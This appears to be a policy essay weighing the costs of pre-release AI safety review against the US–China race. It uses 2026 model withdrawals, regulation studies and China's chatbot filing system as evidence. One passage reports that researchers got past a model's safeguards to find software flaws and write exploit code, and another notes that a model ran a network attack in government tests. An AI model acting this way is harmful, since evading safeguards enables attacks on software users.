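Rohit Krishnan (not Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser) replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, on the blog Strange Loop Canon. He agrees with most of Alexander's points but thinks the method misses the main burdens. He argues that evaluators cannot work separately from the rest of a company, and that coordinating with them slows everyone else down. His example is Facebook's legal department, which he puts at about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, but he says the strain on the business is far greater. He adds that talented young researchers may not want to work under more compliance rules, that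 vague rules create legal uncertainty, and that regulation tends to expand once the machinery for it exists.

Krishnan does not estimate how much greater the strain is. Facebook's lawyers are weak evidence of it, since a large company needs lawyers for contracts and lawsuits even if no one reviews its products. He also accepts that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to justify the slowdown. Several of the laws he cites as sources of uncertainty have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and Utah's rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI. Alexander dislikes the Colorado law too, because it burdens the schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI.

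The evidence on talent is mostly anecdotal. A commenter on Krishnan's post said that the strong researchers they knew wanted to build AI with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and a researcher who likes working for a careful company may still hate doing paperwork for a regulator.

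Krishnan could still be right about how large the hidden costs are. If they brought the total to 20 per cent of training costs, ten times Alexander's figure, the tenfold American advantage would fall to about 8.3-fold and the lead would shrink by one to two months. Alexander considers that he might be off by a factor of ten, and answers that selling advanced chips to China would do much more damage, cutting the advantage to about twofold. That is a good reason to worry about chip sales, but it does not reduce the cost of review.

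Alexander also suggests that safety rules might help the United States stay ahead. Rules on computer security could stop Chinese spies from stealing models, and modest rules now could prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher rules later. Krishnan replies that companies already protect models worth billions of dollars, and that theft did not seem to be driving Chinese progress when he wrote. Both effects are hard to quantify, and a review that only checks whether a model is safe to release would do little to prevent theft.

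Records of how fast developers work would help settle the dispute more than budgets would. For each model, a company could log when training ended, when the examiner got access, how long engineers waited for answers, and when the next model reached a given score on the same tests. If Alexander is right, a developer that comes under review should keep improving its models at nearly the old pace, whereas Krishnan's view implies that the pace should fall by much more than the share of money and staff devoted to compliance. Researchers could compare developers just above a law's threshold with those just below it, before and after the law takes effect. They would have to account for delays that companies would have chosen anyway, especially for their most dangerous models. Companies hold most of this information internally, and embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei wants could collect it.

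### How long testing takes

Public accounts are vague about how long government tests take. News Times reports that AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards in the "weeks" before launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month when it began a limited release. These accounts suggest that the 30 days in the June executive order are roughly as long as officials and companies already need.

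A 30-day review is long by the industry's standards. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to Codersera's *GPT-5.6* (2026), and began releasing GPT-5.6 only 64 days later. OpenAI's release notes (2026) show that the company was rolling out a version of GPT-6.1 by 26 October. A 30-day review would take up almost half of a 64-day interval, but it would not halve the pace of releases if training continued during the review. The review might also overlap with the company's own final tests and so add less than 30 days.

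Delays accumulate if reviews take longer than the interval between models and the examiner has no spare staff. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 64 days, and an examiner who reviews one model at a time takes 90 days for each, the period in an earlier draft of the executive order. Each model then waits 26 days longer than the one before. With five developers working at that pace, the examiner would receive a new model about every 13 days. A statutory deadline prevents such a queue only if the developer may release a model when its review is late. If the model has to stay off the market until the review is finished, the delay depends as much on the examiner's budget as on the wording of the law.

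### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including people in the United States and the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. According to the company, the directive did not explain the security concern in any detail.

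The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says less capable models, including a Chinese one, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the code. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after what *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

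The ban left customers with a slightly worse product even after it ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That raises some doubt about how much the ban improved safety.

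Rivals quickly took advantage. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, report that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government followed a day later with a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its own model as free of the risk of export controls. Palantir, an American defence contractor, also urged customers to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate". Graylin and Rosenwasser regard the three model announcements as responses to the directive. But competitive models take longer than a few days to train, so the directive can have affected only the timing and the marketing. The announcements also don't show how many customers switched. The law firm Greenberg Traurig,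 in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality, a compliance cost for companies that had done nothing wrong.

The directive also affected research. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading AI companies are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of these companies' engineers. Their conclusion overstates the problem, because foreign-born engineers who have become citizens are not foreign nationals. A safety review that applied only to public release would not have kept any engineer from using the company's best model.

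A statutory review with a deadline would normally come before launch and use published criteria. The directive came three days after launch and had no stated end. The government had already helped to test the safeguards, though Sexton points out that the officials who received the report had not taken part in those tests. A review law would therefore prevent a repeat only if it also set rules for dealing with problems found after release, because otherwise a company could wait a month for approval and still lose its product three days later.

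### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partially returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 approved companies. Axios reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected such tight restrictions. The general release followed 13 days later, on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

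Those 13 days are a rough measure of the delay. The true delay was shorter if OpenAI would have staggered the release anyway, and longer if the previous month of government previews had already pushed back the launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, whose technical abilities he called "impressive". He had good reason to be polite, because the same officials might delay his next model. If the changes did make this model safer, the delay had some benefit.

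OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. It went along with the government's request because that was the quickest way to a broad release. The arrangement was legally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI had no guaranteed end date and could tell customers only that general release would come "in the coming weeks". The government vetted both the model and individual customers, but a statutory safety review would not need to vet customers. A deadline would have let OpenAI plan its launch, although a 30-day limit could have made the wait longer than 13 days.

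Anthropic kept its other models available while Fable 5 was offline, so it lost only the extra money the new model would have earned. The company did not give a figure in its statements on the episode. The competition argument also depends on where lost customers go. Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in the week of GPT-5.6's general release, and a customer who switched from OpenAI to one of them stayed with an American developer. Such a switch would leave OpenAI with less money for research, but China would gain nothing directly. RANE, a risk consultancy, nonetheless warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win sales abroad.

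Investors may care more about unpredictable intervention than about delay. Bove described the possibility of the government switching off Anthropic's models at any time as an obstacle to the company's plans to sell shares. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on 30 November, when the company announced that it had postponed training its next model. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and Anthropic published its proposals for legislation at the same time, but investors evidently did not see the postponement as a disaster.

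### Anthropic's pretraining delay

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns from an enormous body of data. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

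The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is probably small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods while they wait, and the eventual training run can benefit. This is compatible with what Amodei says, because a company can fall behind its rivals in the market for six weeks while AI progress overall is delayed by only a few days.

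Anthropic chose the delay and its timing, and did not need an examiner's approval. A review before release would come after pretraining, when most of the research for that AI system was finished. The nearest legal equivalent to Anthropic's delay would be a licence to begin training. If the model is right, a single six-week wait for such a licence would do little to delay dangerous capabilities, as long as research continued. But a licensing law would apply to every large training run, and the model's result for a single delay is weak evidence about the effect of repeated ones.

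Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to work out how much these waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. Lifland gives results for two earlier milestones:

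| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks, once | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait before research use, for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks (Lifland); superintelligence: 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait before research use, for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; nearly all white-collar work: 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland) |
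| 60-day wait before research use, for every new model | Superintelligence: 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

Developers can continue their research with the previous model during each wait, so they lose less progress. But the rule applies again to every new model, and for superintelligence the total delay is more than twice as long as a single wait. These figures all come from one model of a future in which AI takes over AI research, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. The people reporting these estimates also want a stronger slowdown than Amodei proposes, so low estimates help their case.

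A review law that governs only public release mainly costs developers sales, but one that also governs use inside the company delays work on the next model. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both release and internal use when the risk is unacceptable. He also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers did not wait, a 126-day delay would use up about a third to two-thirds of a lead that size.

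## What approval rules did to other industries

Direct evidence about AI review is scarce, so both sides argue from other industries, such as drugs and aviation. Economists have studied several rules that restrict new products or research. Their estimates depend on a comparison with what companies and scientists would have done without the rule, which is hard to work out.

### Drugs

Until 1962 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to block a new drug, and could do so only if the manufacturer had not shown that the drug was safe. After thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, gave the FDA control over clinical trials, and removed the deadline.

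Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many new drugs the 1962 change in the law prevented. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted a model that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, but manufacturers introduced only about 16. The model rests on only 15 annual observations, but it accounts for a sharp fall shortly before the law changed, from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27, so the later shortfall probably had a different cause.

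A comparison with Britain gives a rough check on the American law's effect. In 1960 and 1961 the United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain, but from 1966 to 1971 it introduced 48% fewer. Caution after the thalidomide scandal does not easily explain the change, because the scandal affected Europe more than America. Peltzman thinks the comparison understates the law's damage, because most of the companies behind the British drugs also sold in America and dropped some products that could not recover the cost of American approval. The law therefore slowed some foreign competitors too, but it would not have slowed a company that sold only in its own country, as a Chinese AI developer might.

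Peltzman also asked whether the missing drugs were worth having. If exaggerated claims had misled doctors and patients before 1962, demand for new drugs should have fallen as people learned from experience, and fallen faster than demand for drugs introduced after the law. From this test he concluded that patients lost far more from missing effective drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. He estimated the net loss as equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases. The calculation leaves out safety, which is the purpose of AI review. The method would also be hard to apply to AI, because customers' demand for a model is a poor measure of the harm it might do to other people.

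### Medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices generally only have to register their facilities. A Class II device usually has to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and clearance costs $24 million and takes ten months on average. A Class III device generally needs clinical evidence, and approval costs $75 million on average. These averages come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies.

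Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of medical device into a lower class. The study compares the change in each reclassified type with the change in three control groups: types with a similar record, types with similar medical uses, and types that the FDA reclassified later. When the FDA moved types from Class III to Class II, patents and new devices rose by 140 to more than 300 per cent, depending on the control group. The average type had previously produced about eight patents and one new device a year. Companies with the least experience of the FDA increased their submissions by about 850 per cent, and the most experienced by about 50 per cent. Moving types from Class II to Class I increased patents by 62 per cent, but this result was not statistically significant in the preferred comparison.

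The Class III effects are very large, but they come from only 12 reclassifications, and the FDA chose device types that it already considered relatively safe for their class. The study is therefore good evidence about easing the review of established products. Rogers calls premarket review a compelling approach for high-risk, groundbreaking products.

Serious injuries did not clearly rise after devices moved from Class III to Class II, although the preferred estimate for hospitalisations suggests a sizeable increase. After moves from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 per cent. Rogers attributes this mainly to lawsuits, because manufacturers lost the defence in court that compliance with Class II rules had given them. Larger companies, which had more assets to lose, improved safety most. When the FDA eased rules in 2015 for devices whose manufacturers had no such defence,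 safety did not change.

This supports part of David Sacks's case for product liability, since a review law that shielded compliant AI developers from lawsuits could make them less careful. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A developer whose model helped start a pandemic would owe far more than that, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

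Rogers also finds that lighter review is safer for older types of device than for newer ones. Rogers estimates that moving a type from Class III to Class II makes reported problems more severe only if the type is less than about 30 years old. For a move to Class I, the threshold is about 63 years. Frontier AI models have existed for only a few years, and developers are still discovering how they can fail.

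*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) is more favourable to strict testing. It compares American and European hospitals' use of coronary stents, small tubes that hold an artery open, from 2004 to 2013. Europe required proof only that a stent was safe, while the FDA also required proof that it worked, which often meant a large randomised trial. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier.

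But the American trials gave doctors information they could not get elsewhere. Once a stent entered an American trial, its use in Europe grew and became less erratic, and neither change occurred for stents outside the trials. Grennan and Town built a model of doctors' choices to weigh better information against delay and a smaller choice of stents. They calculate that the best trial length was at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, and that American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one. Europe benefited from the American trials too, and its welfare in this market would have been 6.4 per cent lower if the United States had tested as little as Europe did. Chinese developers could likewise learn from published American tests of AI models without paying for them, although what they learned might also make their models safer.

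Both regions required stents to be safe, so the study measures only the value of proving that they work. It also concerns specialists who follow new trials closely. In a post for the London School of Economics, the two economists advise caution in generalising from stents. Their model suggests that regulators could do better still by learning from devices already in use. If this information were free and as good as trial data, welfare would rise by 15 to 18 per cent. An AI developer could learn this way from a model it runs as a service, but much less from an open-weight model.

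### Privacy and employment rules

Critics of technology regulation often cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It does not require approval before launch, but it adds costs and restricts the use of personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47 per cent. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much, so the losses were not limited to apps nobody wanted. Using a model of the market, they estimate that the law would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32 per cent.

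The study lacks a control group. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that unaffected apps are hard to find because the GDPR covers any company that processes EU residents' data, wherever it is based. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Apple's app store was an obvious comparison and had no similar drop. Google had also announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and it then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, well before the GDPR took effect.

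The Oxford researchers accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, of whom one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. These answers are better evidence that the law had some effect than the loss of a third of all apps, because Google probably caused much of that loss.

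A rule can also discourage companies from growing. In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that firms just below this size were unusually unlikely to innovate. To rule out other explanations, they examined how firms responded to rising demand in their export markets. Most innovated more, but the response was much weaker among firms just below 50 employees. The economists estimated from their model that the rules act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7 per cent, which would lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. The loss was in small improvements, not radical inventions.

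The French rules concern employment, so the 5.7 per cent figure cannot be applied to AI review. A company approaching one of the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds might still hold back to stay below it. However, a French firm can do well with 49 employees, while a developer that limits its spending in this way is unlikely to reach the frontier.

### American stem-cell research after 2001

Most of this research does not measure a country's position relative to its rivals, which is what the competition argument is about. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) does, for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private, state or local money, but those who also held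 federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work in separate laboratories. Few of the permitted lines were useful for treating patients, because mouse cells had contaminated most of them.

The three economists took the most important papers from before the policy and counted how often scientists in the United States and elsewhere cited them each year. Nearly all new work in the field had to cite at least one of these papers, so the citations show where scientists were building on the discovery. To account for wider changes, such as the spread of scientific research to more countries, the economists did the same with papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that emerged at about the same time and that the policy did not affect.

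American research fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the United States regained ground between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, and Furman and colleagues think this was because they found other funding. Harvard, for example, raised money from private donors. The shortfall was also smaller among Americans who worked with foreign partners.

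Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 papers across the whole decade and compared each country's share of them with its share of papers in other fields. They classed ten countries, including Germany, Japan and France, as constrained. Most of these banned human embryonic stem cell research but allowed work on other stem cells.

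| Share of papers, to 2010 | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with constraining rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

By this measure the United States did not fall behind. Britain was a distant second with 8 per cent. State governments replaced some of the federal money, providing $250 million in 2007 alone. Research declined in states that offered no funding and grew in those that did, especially California. Almost 30 per cent of American papers in the field had a foreign co-author.

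Vakili and colleagues conclude that the policy had no significant effect on total American output. This may understate the harm, because an American laboratory first isolated the cells in 1998, and the United States might have expected a larger share of research here than in other fields. The count also does not show who turned the research into patents or treatments.

Interviewees in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance had given them a chance to distinguish themselves in regenerative medicine. But when one country leaves a gap, the rival it fears most does not necessarily fill it. Although China had flexible rules, it produced only 6 per cent of the embryonic stem-cell papers, about half its share in the comparison fields, while Israel, Singapore and South Korea did much better than usual.

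Opponents of AI review can still find support in this episode. Countries that restricted the research itself had less than half their usual share of it, although they may also have been less interested in it. American scientists could get around the funding limits by finding other money, but a law requiring AI review would bind developers no matter who paid for their work. The American slump also lasted two or three years, and a setback that long could end the 6-to-12-month lead that Amodei sees in AI, even if American developers later recovered.

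### Rules that encourage innovation

Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that good environmental rules can make companies more inventive. According to Abiri, they claim that the resulting "innovation offsets" can make up for some of the cost of compliance, or even exceed it. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the evidence in 2017 and found, in Abiri's summary, that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation in cleaner technologies. Their findings support the view that such rules do limited harm and redirect research, but don't show that companies usually come out ahead.

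AI review could redirect research towards safeguards such as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5. But safeguards help a company compete only if customers value them enough to accept drawbacks such as more blocked requests. The stent study gives some reason to expect that they might, since doctors used devices more as trials reduced uncertainty about them. Peltzman considered the same possibility for drugs. If doctors had trouble judging new drugs before 1962, official certification could have increased demand and led to more new drugs, but the number introduced fell.

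Regulation is not the only way to encourage work on safety. Rogers found that after a type of device moved from Class II to the less regulated Class I, its new patents were about twice as likely to include one emphasising safety. If liability was the reason, supporters of AI review should want a law that leaves developers open to lawsuits.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists had a similar dispute in the 1970s over recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Some feared it could create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 leading scientists called for a pause on certain experiments, and the next year they met at Asilomar in California to discuss precautions. The US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in 1976, but only for research it funded. When members of Congress proposed binding rules for everyone, researchers and companies warned that strict rules would push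 the work abroad.

Safety rules sent research abroad in at least one case. In 1978 Walter Gilbert of Harvard took a team to Porton Down, a British government laboratory, to try to clone the human insulin gene, because American guidelines required a level of containment that the team could not get at home. Genentech, a California company, used synthetic genes, which faced lighter restrictions, and produced human insulin in the United States the same year.

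Congress did not pass the bills, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed its guidelines as scientists became more confident that most of the experiments were safe. The United States went on to lead in biotechnology. Both sides can cite this history. The guidelines did not prevent this lead, but they were not binding on companies and did not stay strict for long, so nobody knows what a permanent law would have done.

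### What carries over to AI

A ten-month wait may be tolerable for a stent that will sell for years, but a frontier model would be obsolete before it went on sale, given that GPT-5.6 followed GPT-5.5 after 64 days. A delay is better measured against the product's commercial life. Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School did this with 30 years of FDA data, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. Stern found that new kinds of medical device spent about 34 per cent longer in approval than the first product to follow them. The extra wait took up 16 to 21 per cent of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself. The same share of 64 days would be 10 to 13 days, about as long as the restricted release of GPT-5.6.

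Stern's finding also suggests that review can burden the first company to submit a new kind of product the most, because the regulator still has to work out how to assess it. In AI, that company is usually American. Stern thinks timely official guidance would remove some of the uncertainty, which for AI would mean publishing the tests before developers finish their models.

AI review would affect far fewer companies than device regulation does. In the device study, the companies that responded most to lighter rules were small or new to the FDA. For a young company, $75 million for approval can be prohibitive, but it is tiny next to the cost of training a frontier model. Because there are only about five frontier developers and the main bills set high thresholds, AI review would deter few newcomers, and its proportional effects would probably be far smaller than those found for devices. But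 if the law badly delayed even one of the five, there would be few others to make up for it.

A rule that applies only to release can still reduce research, because companies invest less when they expect to earn less from the result. Device patents increased gradually over several years after the FDA eased approval, which suggests that companies had started new research rather than just filing ideas they already had. AI review could therefore reduce investment in research by lowering what developers expect each model to earn, even if they keep training while they wait for approval. This reduction should be modest if the review takes a month and much larger if it has no deadline. Amodei's proposal would also restrict how developers use new models internally, which affects research directly, so the stem-cell slump is a better guide to its risks than the studies of drugs and devices.

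## What binds Chinese developers and what Beijing wants

Unlike American developers, Chinese developers need official clearance before offering a chatbot to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, reviews these services before launch and can block their release. The premise that Chinese developers face no similar slowdown is therefore wrong if it means that nobody reviews them. It could still be right if the Chinese review is much lighter than those American lawmakers are considering, or if it does not affect the work that produces better models.

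### How a Chinese chatbot gets approval

The CAC's system rests on three sets of rules. The first, from 2021, covers algorithms that recommend content. Companies must assess the security of their service and file a description of the algorithm within ten working days of launch. Officials repeated these duties in the 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", which largely means AI-generated media, and in the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI. All three apply to services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization". For generative AI, this covers the usual chatbots and image generators and sometimes products meant only for businesses.

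A filing deadline after launch suggests simple registration. But the CAC added a second, much tougher procedure for generative AI, according to Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, relied on official documents and on interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe the same double filing in a guide to Chinese law. A company usually goes through these steps:

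1. It files its algorithm with the central CAC, which is largely a formality.
2. It tests its own model and training data, then sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC with its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It opens accounts for the officials, who question the model before launch. Some lawyers said that the CAC has outside agencies do this.
4. If the officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again.
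5. When the CAC accepts the filing, the company can launch the service.

A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed only has to register it with a local office.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said many companies merely register their assessments locally. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan on the main point, that officials get access to a model before launch and can block its release. One lawyer said a company cannot really fail, but it can spend a long time revising and resubmitting.

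### What the examiners test

The tests follow a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped draft it, so some of the companies under review influenced how the review works.

A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out bad answers. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of 31 listed risks. Testers also ask at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second group includes questions on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics.

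The rules also cover training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy", and it must filter everything it does use. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it every week.

| Group of risks | Types | Minimum questions for each type |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography | 8 | 50 |
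| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three-quarters of which concern the first two groups. The 31 risks do not include biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An answer that helped someone make a weapon might count as promoting terrorism or endangering health, but the tests cover only a model's answers to questions. A model that could carry out a long attack on a corporate network, as Anthropic's Mythos did in British tests, could pass if its answers were acceptable.

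The pass mark, which allows up to 100 bad answers in 1,000, would also be far too low for catastrophic risks. A regulator might tolerate that rate of insults or political errors, but a model that gave usable instructions for a biological weapon one time in ten would be extremely dangerous.

The cost of this kind of exam is also a poor guide to what a catastrophic-risk review would cost. Generating 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $30 at the price OpenAI listed for GPT-5.6, while a thorough set of week-long cyber tasks could cost millions of dollars. The Chinese exam needs staff to read the answers, but they do not have to be experts in virology or hacking.

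### Waiting times, numbers and penalties

Beijing city officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is twice the 30 days in Trump's June executive order. A well-prepared company can be quicker. Baidu released its Ernie Bot chatbot 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, though it had had a draft to study since April.

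Chinese companies may not have to wait again for every new model. After an important update, the national standard requires only that the company repeat its own safety assessment. In September and October 2026, the CAC accepted 133 new filings and recorded a change to only one existing filing. Some of the new filings may have been for new versions of existing services, but companies often seem to improve a service without going back to the regulator. American proposals for pre-release testing would cover each new frontier model. A 30-day review every few months could easily delay a developer longer in total than a single two-month wait.

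The number of approvals has grown quickly. The CAC had accepted 190 filings by August 2024 and 748 by the end of 2025, 446 of them in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245 filings, plus 955 registered apps, according to the CAC's latest notice on filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026).

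Few of these are frontier models. According to Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial*, developers had built 92 of the 201 models then on file in the city independently and had made the other 109 by adapting models already on file. The CAC publishes only its approvals, so outsiders can't tell how many companies gave up. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45 per cent had completed filing. But research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to launch them.

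Companies that break the rules risk fines, suspension or blacklisting, as Graylin and Rosenwasser note. Enforcement intensified sharply in late 2025, according to *China TMT*, a review of Chinese regulation by the law firm Bird & Bird. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, the law firm Merits & Tree reported in July. The number of products is more than ten times the number of filed services, so the campaign must have reached far beyond the major developers. The campaign shows that the CAC has the staff and the will to police AI, but removing content takes different skills from testing whether a model can design a pathogen.

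The national standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models often.

### Internal use and open weights

The Interim Measures apply when a company offers generative AI to the public in China. Hogue-Spears points out in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that they do not cover research and internal tools. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model and use it to help build the next one without filing anything. It can also launch abroad while it waits for approval at home, and Bit Wise thinks some companies may do so.

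Open-weight models are a larger gap. The national standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface, which does not obviously cover a company that only posts a model's parameters online. Chinese companies publish many of their best models this way. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may introduce graded controls on these models. Until it does, foreigners can download a powerful Chinese model that officials have never tested for dangerous abilities.

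An American law that applied only to public release would also exempt internal use. If Congress instead adopted Amodei's proposal, which covers internal use, American developers' research would be restricted in a way that Chinese developers' research is not.

### Does the Chinese system show that review is cheap?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that China has proved that review before launch "can coexist with a fast-moving industry". Hogue-Spears adds that public requirements help companies plan, and that those that prepare their evidence in advance can launch faster. In June 2026, a sudden directive from Washington forced Anthropic to shut its customers out of Fable 5 for more than two weeks, whereas a Chinese company at least knows which documents it has to submit.

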